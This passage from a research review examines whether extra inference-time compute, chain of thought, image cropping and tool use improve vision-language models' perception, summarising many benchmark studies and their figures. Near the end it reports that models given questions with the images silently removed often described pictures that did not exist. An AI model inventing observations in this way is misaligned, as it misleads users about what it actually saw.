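People can also do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on versions of six psychology tasks on which deliberate thought hurts human performance. Chain of thought clearly lowered accuracy on three, including a face-matching task, and had mixed effects on the others. The parallel can help predict where reasoning will do harm, but it is weak evidence of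 a shared cause, because a person in a face-recognition experiment has to remember a face that is no longer in view, while a model still has the image tokens.

### Deciding when to think

If reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could save computation and avoid errors by choosing when to reason. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* reports that simple classifiers can often predict, from a model's internal state before it answers, whether reasoning will help and how long it will need to be. The signals were clearer in models trained to reason.

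A system can also decide when to stop the reasoning while the model is writing. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) finds that vision-language models can make the separate visual judgements in a question without reasoning but have more trouble combining them. During reasoning, the combined answer can often be read from the model's internal state before the model stops writing. A small detector that ended the reasoning at that point shortened the chains and improved average accuracy across MMStar and RealWorldQA. Part of the improvement came from chains that would otherwise have ended without an answer, which is unrelated to forgetting the image. Responses that never reach an answer may also account for some of the accuracy lost when reasoning is very long.

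Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkWise*, build the decision into training. The model answers each question several times, and the method measures how much attention it pays to the image early in each response. It marks a response as weak if its attention falls well below the average for that question. It then rewards or penalises length according to both attention and correctness:

| Attention to the image | Final answer | Effect on length |
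|---|---|---|
| Strong | Right | Rewards shorter reasoning |
| Strong | Wrong | Rewards longer reasoning, especially on hard questions |
| Weak | Right | Penalises reasoning of above-average length |
| Weak | Wrong | No reward or penalty for length |

The idea is that more reasoning is worthwhile when the model has attended to the image but not yet solved the problem. A separate reward favours correct answers produced with strong attention to the image.

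*ThinkWise* raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 45.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 50.2%, and cut its average response from 338 to 229 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.8%, and its responses were about 17% shorter. More than half of the smaller model's improvement came from a single counting benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 76.6%. It gained an average of 2.3 points on the other seven.

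These gains don't seem to come from shorter responses. On the counting benchmark, the larger model's responses grew from 100 to 123 tokens while its accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.7%. When Zhou and colleagues combined their method with two other training algorithms, average accuracy rose by 14.1 and 4.8 points, even though responses became 11% and 34% longer.

The team also filtered the training questions by difficulty, first removing the easiest and later the hardest. Without this filtering, the smaller model's counting accuracy fell back to 56.7%, so the perception rewards alone don't explain the improvement. Removing the separate reward for attention lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger one. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Tian and colleagues, in which rewarding attention had almost no effect. The results may differ because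 *ThinkWise* compares attention only between responses to the same question, and only in the early part of each response. Zhou and colleagues caution that attention does not directly measure whether a model has perceived something correctly.

Another approach is to keep the reasoning but tie it more closely to the image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained Gemma3-4B to include coordinates in its reasoning, as points or boxes marking the objects it mentions. On two counting benchmarks and four spatial reasoning benchmarks, it did better than both the original model and a version trained to reason without coordinates. On spatial reasoning, it matched and sometimes beat the much larger Gemma3-27B. Coordinates also make mistakes easier to find, because a person or a program can check whether the named object is at the marked location.

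## What happens when compute is spent on looking again

In most of the experiments so far, models used the extra compute to write more text. A model can also use it to look at the image again, by cropping, enlarging or measuring part of it and reading the result as new input. The model is then no longer limited to what it picked up in a single reading. If new views reliably raise scores, then inference-time compute can help perception, and the earlier results show only that writing more text does little to improve it.

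OpenAI introduced this approach, which it called "thinking with images", in 2025 with its reasoning model o3 (Avogaro, Debnath and colleagues, 2026, *SPARC*). The usual test is V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, such as the colour of someone's scarf. The hard part is finding the object and viewing it at a sufficient size. After that the answer is usually obvious, so V* tests perception with very little reasoning.

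### What a second view can add

A model looks again by writing a request, either the coordinates of a rectangle or a short program. Software outside the model carries out the request on the original image file and returns a crop, an altered picture or a number. The encoder turns any returned picture into new image tokens, and the model continues with both the old and new tokens.

On the bakery chart, bars of 50 and 52 differ in height by 7 pixels, half the height of one patch. Suppose the original file is four times as wide and as high as the version the encoder received. In a full-size crop of the bars, the difference is 28 pixels, or two patches, and the crop contains detail missing from the first view. If the file is no larger than the first view, enlarging part of it adds no detail, but it can still help because it spreads the same pixels over more patches, and the encoder may then preserve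 more of them.

A program can also bypass the encoder by measuring the image's pixels directly. Suppose a chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 80 over 280 pixels, and the program counts 175 rows of coloured pixels from the horizontal axis to the top of the third bar. The bar's value is then 175/280 × 80 = 50. The model receives this value as text, so it doesn't have to estimate the bar's height from the image.

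Avogaro and colleagues measured how much the missing detail matters on V*. They shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, and gave Qwen3-VL-4B crops from around the object's known position. With accurate crops, the model did about as well as it did with the full-size photograph, so it could evidently answer the questions once it had the relevant detail. Even crops that overlapped the object by only 20% helped more than doubling the main image's longer side to 512 pixels.

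In normal use, nobody tells the model where the object is, so SPARC works in two stages. The model first gives only the coordinates of the regions that seem relevant to the question, then answers using the image and crops of those regions. The crops come from the original file, but the team limited them to the same size as the main image. The table gives the gain in average accuracy on V* and HR-Bench, another benchmark of high-resolution images, which has 4K and 8K versions.

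| Model | First view 256 pixels | First view 512 pixels | Full-size first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +9.3 | +11.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.0 | +5.4 | +0.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | +0.6 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | +1.6 | +2.6 | +1.3 |

The average gain from a second view was 3.9 points when the first view was 256 pixels, 5.9 when it was 512 pixels and 1.5 when it was the full-size image. The smaller gain at full size is consistent with the information argument, because the first view already contains most of the detail. All four models gained more at 512 pixels than at 256, although the gain should be largest at 256 under that argument. A likely reason is that the right region is harder to choose from a very coarse view. The experiment with known positions supports this, since accurate crops removed nearly all of the disadvantage of a 256-pixel image.

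Letting the model crop freely while it reasons worked less well, lowering Qwen3-VL-4B's average from 41.7% to 36.8% with a 256-pixel first view. On very large satellite images, free cropping lowered the score from 53.5% to 48.3% even when the first view was full-size, while the two-stage method raised it to 54.8%. Avogaro and colleagues attribute the drops to the long mixture of text and images, which small models handle poorly.

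### Choosing where to look

In *Test-Time Scaling over Perception*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "grounding paradox" for the problem that a model must choose which region to look at before it has seen the detail that would guide the choice. Suppose someone asks for the number on a particular trader's badge in a photograph of a crowded market, and every badge is blurred in the first view. If the model enlarges the wrong trader's badge, it will read a clear number and have no obvious reason to doubt it. Jiang and colleagues argue that models rarely recover from such a mistake within one chain of reasoning.

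A system that makes several separate attempts can look in different places. If each of eight attempts has an independent 30% chance of inspecting the right region, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. But the system still has to recognise which attempt that was. If most of the others produced the same wrong trader's number, an ordinary vote would select it. And if nothing in the first view indicates where the right region is, each attempt's chance may be close to zero, and more attempts will hardly help.

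The TTSP method makes 32 attempts in four rounds of eight. After each round, it discards the three attempts with the least certain words and coordinates. From the strongest of the remaining attempts, the model compiles a list of confirmed observations and a list of disagreements, each with a place to look next. In later rounds, half the attempts start from these lists and half start without them. The final answer is decided by a weighted vote over all the attempts that were not discarded.

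Jiang and colleagues compared TTSP with other methods that used the same number of attempts. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Self-consistency, 32 attempts | TTSP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 90.6% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| HR-Bench-4K | 80.0% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| HR-Bench-8K | 76.9% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| TreeBench, perception | 60.4% | 64.4% | 70.5% |
| MathVista | 68.9% | 73.2% | 77.2% |
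| LogicVista | 47.9% | 54.6% | 59.8% |
| MathVision | 21.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

Inference-time compute can clearly help with perception questions. TTSP raised scores by 7.1 points on HR-Bench-8K and by 10.1 on TreeBench's perception questions, comparable to the gains on mathematics and logic. Even plain voting added 5.6 points on HR-Bench-8K, more than it added on MathVista.

It is less clear that TTSP gains mainly by finding better evidence. It beat self-consistency by only 1.5 to 2.1 points on V* and HR-Bench, but by 4.0 to 5.2 points on the three mathematics and logic benchmarks, where finding a small object is rarely the problem. Its lead of 6.1 points on TreeBench's perception questions fits the explanation better, but amounts to nine questions out of 149. On VisualProbe, which sorts questions by how hard the target is to find, TTSP with the 8B model led the best rival method by 3.8 points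 on hard questions, 0.8 on medium ones and 2.0 on easy ones. Jiang and colleagues describe the lead as narrowest on the easy questions, but in their figures it is narrowest on the medium ones.

TreeBench provides more direct evidence because the correct region is known. In the first round, the regions TTSP inspected overlapped less with the correct ones than did those inspected by RTWI, the strongest rival method. TTSP's overlap then grew in every round and eventually passed RTWI's. Voting can't change which regions a model has inspected, so at least part of the improvement came from looking in better places.

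The comparison is also imperfectly matched. TTSP needs three extra calls to update its lists, and the model receives the image again in each one. TTSP still generated fewer tokens in total than RTWI, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the benefit of the lists from that of the extra calls.

Differences in set-up between studies can also be larger than the gains they report. On V* and the two versions of HR-Bench, the baseline for Qwen3-VL-4B averages 82.5% in this study and 72.6% in the SPARC study with full-size images. SPARC raises the average to 74.8%, which is still well below this study's baseline, so the two methods' scores aren't comparable.

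### Checking visual steps

More views also give a system more chances to make a wrong observation, and checking an observation usually means reading the image again.

TTSP uses two partial substitutes. One is the model's uncertainty, averaged over the most uncertain tokens in each attempt. In attempts with lower uncertainty, the model was more often correct and had usually inspected better regions. Replacing this measure with any of five others, such as the probability of the final answer, lowered average accuracy by less than a point. Measures that rely on the model's confidence cannot catch errors the model makes confidently.

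The other substitute is the list of observations. The model confirms a claim only if no attempt contradicts it, it is directly visible in the image, and it is both plausible and relevant. With the 8B model, TTSP averaged 89.8% on V* and HR-Bench, compared with 87.4% for self-consistency. The list matters more than filtering by uncertainty, since removing the list lowered the average to 87.7%, while removing the filter lowered it to 88.9%.

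However, the auditor is the same model that made the observations. If every attempt misreads a detail in the same way, the claim can pass all the checks, and the attempts that use the list then receive it as an established fact. The fresh attempts in each round guard against this only if some of them read the detail correctly. Jiang and colleagues suggest training a separate verifier that examines the crops themselves.

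*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how well a separate model can judge visual steps. GPT-5.4 graded whether each requested change to an image was relevant, whether it was carried out correctly and whether the model being tested then used the result. Two people who reviewed the grades for 240 chains of reasoning found 74.8% of the relevance grades and 70.2% of the execution grades fully reasonable, and most of the rest partly reasonable. Such grades are accurate enough to compare averages across thousands of steps, but they would often mislead a system that relied on them for a single answer.

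### Measuring in small steps

A model can also examine an image more carefully without receiving a new view. Li and colleagues developed perception-time scaling to stop models from judging distances on DisTANCE at a glance. The method breaks each estimate into small comparisons. The model chooses one line in the picture as its unit, represents it as a row of ten symbols, and works out how many times the unit fits along the distance being measured.

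In one question, the model must find the ratio of an image's height to the shortest side of a purple triangle. The trained model used that side as its unit, wrote out eight full units and a remainder of 0.4, and answered 8.4, about 2% above the correct ratio of 8.21. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B guessed a height of 10 and a side of 5, and answered 2.

To teach the procedure, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on another 6,000 questions, with larger rewards for closer estimates. They also trained versions that answered directly or used an ordinary chain of thought, on images from the same source. The table gives the share of answers within 10% of the true value, on DisTANCE and on versions of its length and perimeter questions with shapes that were absent from the training images:

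| Training | DisTANCE | New shapes, length | New shapes, perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Examples of ordinary chain of thought | 13.7% | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| Examples of small comparisons | 16.3% | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, direct answers | 40.7% | 19.0% | 30.0% |
| Chain-of-thought examples, then reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Small-comparison examples, then reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 20.0% | 36.0% |

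The full method raised accuracy from 8.0% to 64.7%, but more than half of this gain needed no extra steps when answering, because reinforcement learning with direct answers had already reached 40.7%. The small comparisons added the other 24.0 points. A version that went through the same two stages of training with an ordinary chain of thought scored 27.0 points below the full method and slightly below direct answers, so the benefit came from the content of the extra text, not its length.

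The 24 points still combine two effects. Learning to compare lengths may have improved the model's perception in general, and carrying out the comparisons may help with each new question. To separate them, Li and colleagues would have had to make the fully trained model answer some questions directly.

The benefit was much smaller outside the training conditions. On the new shapes, the lead over direct-answer training shrank to 1 point for length and 6 for perimeter. The lead was 9.3 points on a test of comparing two lines in geometric figures and 3 points on a test of judging the heights of LEGO objects. The smaller 3B model also gained less on DisTANCE itself, where the small comparisons beat direct answers by an average of about 7 points across the three tasks.

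The procedure involves no crops or other new views, so the model must have made better use of the image tokens it already had, unless training also changed the encoder. In either case, inference-time compute could reach a higher score than the original model's low one. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a measurement aid, which helps only if the model reads it accurately. Ruler marks along the edges of the image raised the model's partial-credit score from 35.7% to 42.0%, but the share of answers within 10% stayed at 15.3%.

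### Whether the tools produce the gains

Models that write code to process images do better on V* than the ordinary models they were trained from. The code may not be responsible for the improvement, because learning to use tools also involves a lot of other training. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, using Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open models that can crop and edit images by writing programs.

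The team ran each model normally and then with an instruction to reason only in text. Thyme scored 82.7% on V* with tools and 83.8% without them. Qwen2.5-VL, the ordinary model in the comparison, scored 78.5%, so Thyme kept all of its advantage without tools. The team also trained a third model on material from DeepEyesV2's training data with the tool calls removed, and it scored 83.2%.

Of the problems that Thyme solved with tools, 96.0% were also solved by Thyme without tools or by the text-only model. For DeepEyesV2, the figure was 93.2%. This measure favours the two attempts without tools, because it counts a problem if either succeeds, and some of those successes will be lucky guesses.

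Thyme's result is also weak evidence about the effect of looking again. Guo, Yu and colleagues analysed tool use in 28,144 of DeepEyesV2's answers but only 804 of Thyme's, which suggests that Thyme rarely called its tools. If so, forbidding tool calls would hardly change its score.

On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answer was right only with the tool in 9.3% of cases and right only without it in 9.4%, so the tools had almost no net effect on accuracy. Removing them had a larger effect on some benchmarks, lowering the score by 8.4 points on TreeBench and 4.8 on ChartQA, although the unfamiliar instruction may have caused some of the loss. The text-only model scored slightly higher on TreeBench than DeepEyesV2 did with tools.

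The team then altered finished chains of reasoning before the model gave its final answer. On photographs of real scenes, when they blanked out the tool's result but kept the model's code, DeepEyesV2's answers stayed right or stayed wrong on 90.0% of questions. When they kept the result but removed the code, the figure was 82.8%, about the same as with no tools at all. The answers apparently depended more on the code the model had written than on the picture it got back. In one example, a model's code reloaded the original photograph without cropping or enlarging it, which could not have provided new evidence.

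These results and SPARC's are both consistent with the idea that crops help when they contain detail the first view lacked, and that training a model to request crops doesn't guarantee that it will request useful ones.

### Edited and imagined images

Some systems return an edited image instead of a crop, for instance with an object highlighted or a line added to a geometric figure. Yan and colleagues tested this on 1,200 problems. They first removed problems that a model could usually solve from a written description alone, so the remaining ones depended more on the image. The test had four conditions, in which models reasoned in text, planned edits that were never made, received the edited images, or received images with deliberate errors.

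| Model | Text reasoning | Edits planned only | Edited images | Images with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Compared with text reasoning, edited images lowered the scores of three models and barely changed o3's. Images with errors lowered all four scores further and changed about a third to a half of each model's answers. The models were therefore using the images, but they didn't gain much from the correct ones.

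Poor editing explains part of this. According to GPT-5.4's grades, the models nearly always requested a relevant change, but the separate program that made the edits often carried it out badly. Yet even when GPT-5.4 graded the edits as fully correct, receiving them had a net effect of only −1.2 to +0.9 points compared with planning alone. Highlighting an object or adding a line may help a model organise its reasoning, but it adds no new detail about the scene. Requesting edits can also distract the model. GPT-5.5's geometry score fell from 81% to 60% when it only planned edits, and to 46% when it received the results.

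In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the outside tools and trained Qwen2.5-VL to generate visual tokens that stand for the picture a tool would have returned. This made the model 3.6 times as fast as DeepEyesV2 on HR-Bench-8K. But the model produces these tokens from its first reading of the image, so they can't restore detail that the first reading lost. Replacing the visual tokens with a meaningless token during the first stage of training lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on perception benchmarks and 1.1 on reasoning benchmarks.

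In one of Chen and colleagues' failed cases, the model misread the image, generated visual tokens to look again and repeated the mistake. They conclude that re-examining an image is unlikely to recover missing evidence when perception is inadequate. That holds for views the model generates, but their experiment gives little reason to extend it to crops from a larger file, which can contain the missing evidence.

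The same study includes an unusually direct comparison of how much text perception and reasoning questions need. After excessive training, the model's written reasoning shrank to a fixed phrase of about 10 tokens. Its average score fell by 2.6 points on perception benchmarks and by 12.2 on reasoning benchmarks. The extra training may have damaged the model in other ways, but that alone wouldn't explain why its reasoning scores fell so much more.

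GPT-5.5 classified the wrong answers by type of error. Those it attributed to perception had a median length of 216 tokens, almost the same as the 214-token median for correct answers, while those it attributed to reasoning had a median of about 305. Misreading an image apparently doesn't trigger longer reasoning, so answer length is a poor signal of when to look at the image again.

### Tool use in current models

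Most of these experiments used small open models, but Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests leading models from late 2026 on 161 questions about scientific images. Every model can run code and inspect images, and a question counts as solved only if the model answers it correctly in three separate runs. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

Models that made more tool calls to examine images didn't reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Artificial Analysis also finds that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. But Claude might have scored much lower without the extra calls, since a model that reads images less accurately at first may need more measurements to reach the same answer. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to run each model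 with different limits on its tool use.

One question shows how differently the models work. It asks for the approximate molecular weight of a protein, which appears as a faint spot in a laboratory image with a scale in kilodaltons along the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image to four times its size, looked at it once more and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons. The file is only 412 by 409 pixels, so the enlargement probably added no detail, though it may have made the existing detail easier to read. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to reach the same answer, measuring the positions of the marks on the scale and calculating a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons for the spot.

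Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but answered 50–70. It seems to have measured and repeatedly checked the position of the printed label, which is at about 53, instead of the position of the spot itself.

The repeated runs suggest that accuracy could still improve a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three runs, but solved only 45% and 63%, respectively, in all three. A checker that always recognised a correct answer among the three attempts would bring both models to about 75%.

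## How the questions in a benchmark set the gain it reports

A benchmark usually reports a single gain across all its questions. If extra compute helps with some kinds of question and not others, that gain depends on how many of each kind the benchmark contains. Two benchmarks can therefore report very different gains for the same model and method without either being wrong.

### The weighted average

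Suppose a benchmark contains k kinds of question. Its overall gain G is

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

Here g₁ is the gain on the first kind of question, w₁ is that kind's share of the benchmark, and so on. The shares add up to 1. Some benchmarks report the average of their category scores instead of the score over all questions. Every category then has the same share, however many questions it contains.

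Sammani and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that chain of thought raised their scores by an average of 10.0 points on WeMath and lowered them by 4.4 on RealWorldQA. A benchmark that drew half its questions from each would show a gain of 2.8 points. If 80% of the questions came from WeMath, the gain would be 7.1 points, and if only 20% did, there would be a loss of 1.5. At about 31%, the gain on WeMath questions and the loss on RealWorldQA questions would cancel out, and the benchmark would show no effect.

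The formula only combines the gains for categories such as "perception". Those gains vary with the model and the method, and a category can itself mix different kinds of questions. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining a gain already measured than for predicting the gain on a new benchmark.

### GPT-5.2 on MMStar

MMStar is a good example because it weights its six categories equally and Sammani and colleagues published scores for each. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy with direct answers and with chain of thought. The last column gives the average gain for the seven Qwen models in the same study, calculated from their category scores. Instance reasoning means reasoning about the attributes and relations of particular objects in the picture.

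| Category | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, chain of thought | Gain | Average gain, Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 76.3% | 73.5% | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Fine-grained perception | 58.5% | 61.4% | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Instance reasoning | 73.9% | 74.8% | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 61.6% | 72.9% | +11.4 | +8.3 |
| Mathematics | 52.2% | 82.4% | +30.2 | +12.4 |
| Science and technology | 52.5% | 62.1% | +9.5 | −0.3 |
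| **All six** | **62.5%** | **71.2%** | **+8.7** | **+3.2** |

Mathematics contributes 5.0 points of GPT-5.2's 8.7-point gain. With the same model, prompt and scoring, a benchmark of only the two perception categories would have shown a gain of 0.0 points, and one of only logic and mathematics would have shown a gain of 20.8.

The gain in mathematics is so large partly because GPT-5.2 starts from a low score. Its direct answers are right 52.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the far smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

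The result also depends on how researchers sort the categories. Sammani and colleagues class science as perception-focused because they think its questions typically need little or no reasoning. GPT-5.2 gained 3.2 points on perception with science included, but nothing without it. The label suits the Qwen models better, since their science scores hardly changed on average. GPT-5.2 may have enough scientific knowledge to benefit from working through a problem, but the researchers didn't test this.

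Instance reasoning counts as reasoning, but chain of thought raised scores on it by only about a point for GPT-5.2 and for the Qwen models. That is closer to the results for perception than to those for logic. Including instance reasoning lowers GPT-5.2's average gain on reasoning from 20.8 points to 14.2.

Methods with similar overall gains can also affect individual categories differently. Self-refinement raised GPT-5.2's total score by 8.8 points, almost exactly as much as chain of thought did, but it lowered coarse perception by 6.6 points, compared with 2.8 for chain of thought. A more structured reasoning prompt raised scores in all six categories, including coarse perception by 2.6 points and fine-grained perception by 4.5. Differences of two or three points in one category may be due to chance, but the gains in logic and mathematics are much too large to be.

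### A reasoning benchmark that depends on perception

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is one of the best-known tests of reasoning in AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that vision-language models fail at these puzzles mainly because they misread the grids.

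The team compared two ways of presenting a puzzle. In the usual one, the model receives all the images and then answers. In the two-stage version, it first describes each image in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions can't contain hints about the rule. It then solves the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

They did this on three ARC-style datasets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the model has to find a concept that one set of drawings shares and another set lacks. ACRE shows which objects make a board light up, and the model has to predict what a new combination will do. The team also read the models' reasoning on 50 to 100 puzzles per dataset and traced each failure to the step where it began.

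| Dataset and model | Success, one stage | Success, two stages | Failures from perception, one stage | Failures from perception, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% | 39 of 44 | 24 of 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% | 32 of 38 | 13 of 27 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% | 32 of 38 | 25 of 32 |

The abstract reports that about 80% of failures stem from perception. The counts for the usual presentation add up to 103 of 120, or 86%.

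That figure overstates how many puzzles the models would solve if they read the images correctly. The team assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and reading the images comes first. If a model misread a puzzle and would also have missed the rule, the failure was counted only as a perception failure. In the two-stage version, perception failures fell from 103 to 62, but reasoning failures doubled from 17 to 34. Apparently, the models correctly read some puzzles they had misread before, but still failed to solve them.

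Wang, Huang and colleagues credit the whole improvement to better perception, arguing that describing the images separately doesn't make the rule easier to find. But the descriptions also take a lot of extra inference-time compute, and a rule may be easier to find once the grids are in words. A second experiment on ACRE is more convincing. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 still solved the puzzles, its success rate rose from 34.5% to 82.5%. GPT-4o alone scored 93.0%, so most of the difference between the two models on this dataset seems to come from reading the images.

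Sammani and colleagues, by contrast, found that describing the image first barely changed scores on WeMath, LogicVista or RealWorldQA. Descriptions could be more useful here because an ARC-style puzzle contains several images and because the prompts directed the model's attention to objects, colours and shapes. In any case, extra compute can raise the score on a reasoning benchmark by improving how the model reads the pictures, and the overall gain alone isn't enough to detect this.

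The study's models are old, and scores on ARC itself have risen a lot since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, solved 91.25% of the private test puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, also with a special set-up.

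The 86% figure therefore describes GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, and it may not apply to current models or even to every system of the same period. Some systems receive ARC grids as lists of numbers, so they have no picture to misread. This format makes the puzzles much harder for people, who normally see the shapes at a glance.

### A perception benchmark that rewards thinking

*PerceptionComp* (2026) has "perception" in its name, but its questions can take several steps to answer. It contains 1,114 multiple-choice questions about 279 busy videos, such as city walks, sports competitions and house tours. One question asks for the colour of a cyclist's vest. To identify the right cyclist, the viewer must find a shop with a glass cube for an entrance, then two food trucks of the same colour beside it, and then the moment when the camera passes the nearer truck and a matching SUV appears on the right.

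The observations needed to answer each question require no specialist knowledge or mathematics, but many of them depend on earlier ones. The annotators checked that every condition in a question was necessary, so that a model couldn't skip part of it. People who could watch each video only once answered 19.0% correctly, about the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Ordinary participants who could rewatch the videos scored 85.1%, and experts with unlimited time scored 100%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 46.0%.

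When the team raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 1,024 tokens to 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 on a subset of 500 questions, its accuracy consistently rose. The suggested reason is that a longer chain of reasoning helps the model keep track of which person or object it has identified and which conditions remain. That would fit the finding in *From Perception to Integration* that reasoning mainly helps models combine visual judgements.

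Comparisons between models are less clear. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o by 11.0 points, but the two differ in much more than inference-time compute. *PerceptionComp* also presents Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6.2-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash as a benefit of reasoning, although both models can reason before they answer.

The Qwen3-VL series again provides more closely matched pairs. The Thinking version scored 0.2 points lower than the Instruct version at 8 billion parameters, 1.3 points higher at 30 billion and 4.2 points higher at 235 billion. On general medical images, the Thinking version did worse than the Instruct version in every pair that *Sage-Med* covers. Both benchmarks test perception, but questions that chain several observations require more reasoning.

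More visual input helped too. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 27.0% with 16 frames per video to 34.8% with 64. o3's reported accuracy rose from 34.0% with 16 frames to 43.5% with 50, but 43.5% is also its score on the full benchmark, so this comparison may mix two sets of questions.

The number of steps doesn't reliably predict how hard a question is for a model. Experts sorted the questions into three levels, mainly by the number and difficulty of their conditions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 37.3% at the easiest level to 24.4% at the hardest, while o3's stayed at about 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 43.8% to 47.9%.

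In a study of the Gemini 3 models' failures, the first mistake came most often at the third step (40% of cases) and rarely at the first (5%). Reviewers attributed 60% of these mid-chain mistakes to spatial errors, such as choosing an object that matched the description but was in the wrong place.

The subtitle of *BLINK-Twice* describes it as a reasoning benchmark on visual perception. Chain of thought and self-criticism could raise scores on it but often produced unstable and redundant reasoning, while looking at the image repeatedly helped across models.

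### Questions that need no image

A benchmark can also contain questions that a model can answer from the text alone. Some reveal the answer in their wording, and others require only facts that the model learned in training. For example, a model asked for the height of a refrigerator in a picture can give the usual height of a refrigerator.

Questions that can be answered without the image can make a gain in text reasoning look like a gain in visual ability. Suppose they make up 40% of an image benchmark, and chain of thought adds 15 points on them but only 2 on the rest. The benchmark will report a gain of 7.2 points, only 1.2 of which come from questions that need the image. If the 40% are instead simple factual questions that the model answers correctly with or without reasoning, the reported gain will be 1.2 points, understating the 2-point gain on questions that need the image.

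Two benchmarks from 2024, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, were designed to exclude these questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how MMStar was built by taking questions from existing benchmarks, excluding those that language models answered correctly without the image, and then reviewing the rest by hand. MMMU-Pro was built from MMMU, starting with the removal of questions that text-only models answered correctly.

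Brown and colleagues' tests show why the filtering was necessary. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. The team limited it to ten tokens per answer and counted refusals as wrong, so a model with room to reason might have done better. On MMStar, a small language model without the images scored 24.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests the filtering worked, but GPT-5.2 is far more capable and may be able to answer more of MMStar from the text. Sammani and colleagues report no test of GPT-5.2 without images, so it is unclear how much of its 8.7-point gain depended on them.

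### Thinking without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two of Google's Gemini models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, after removing the images or videos without telling the models. The models often described pictures that didn't exist, and they kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had when the images or videos were included. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

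These percentages make the benchmarks look worse than they are because they include lucky guesses. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions would keep about 42% of that score by guessing at random, since guessing gets 25% of them right. Even so, the results show that newer models may be able to answer questions without the image that the text-only models of 2024 could not, so a filtered benchmark can become less dependent on the image over time.

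The team ran every model with extended thinking and reports that it raised accuracy in all cases, both with the images and without them. This is direct evidence that part of the gain on an image benchmark can come from better reasoning about the text. If thinking adds 6 points with the images and 4 without them, for example, most of the gain may have little to do with vision. The 2-point difference is only a rough estimate of the gain from vision, because a model may answer the same question from the picture when it has one and from the text when it doesn't.

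The wording of the test also matters. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when the team told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without telling it. A developer who filters questions by asking models to guess may therefore keep many that a model can answer without the image.

### Patterns in the answers

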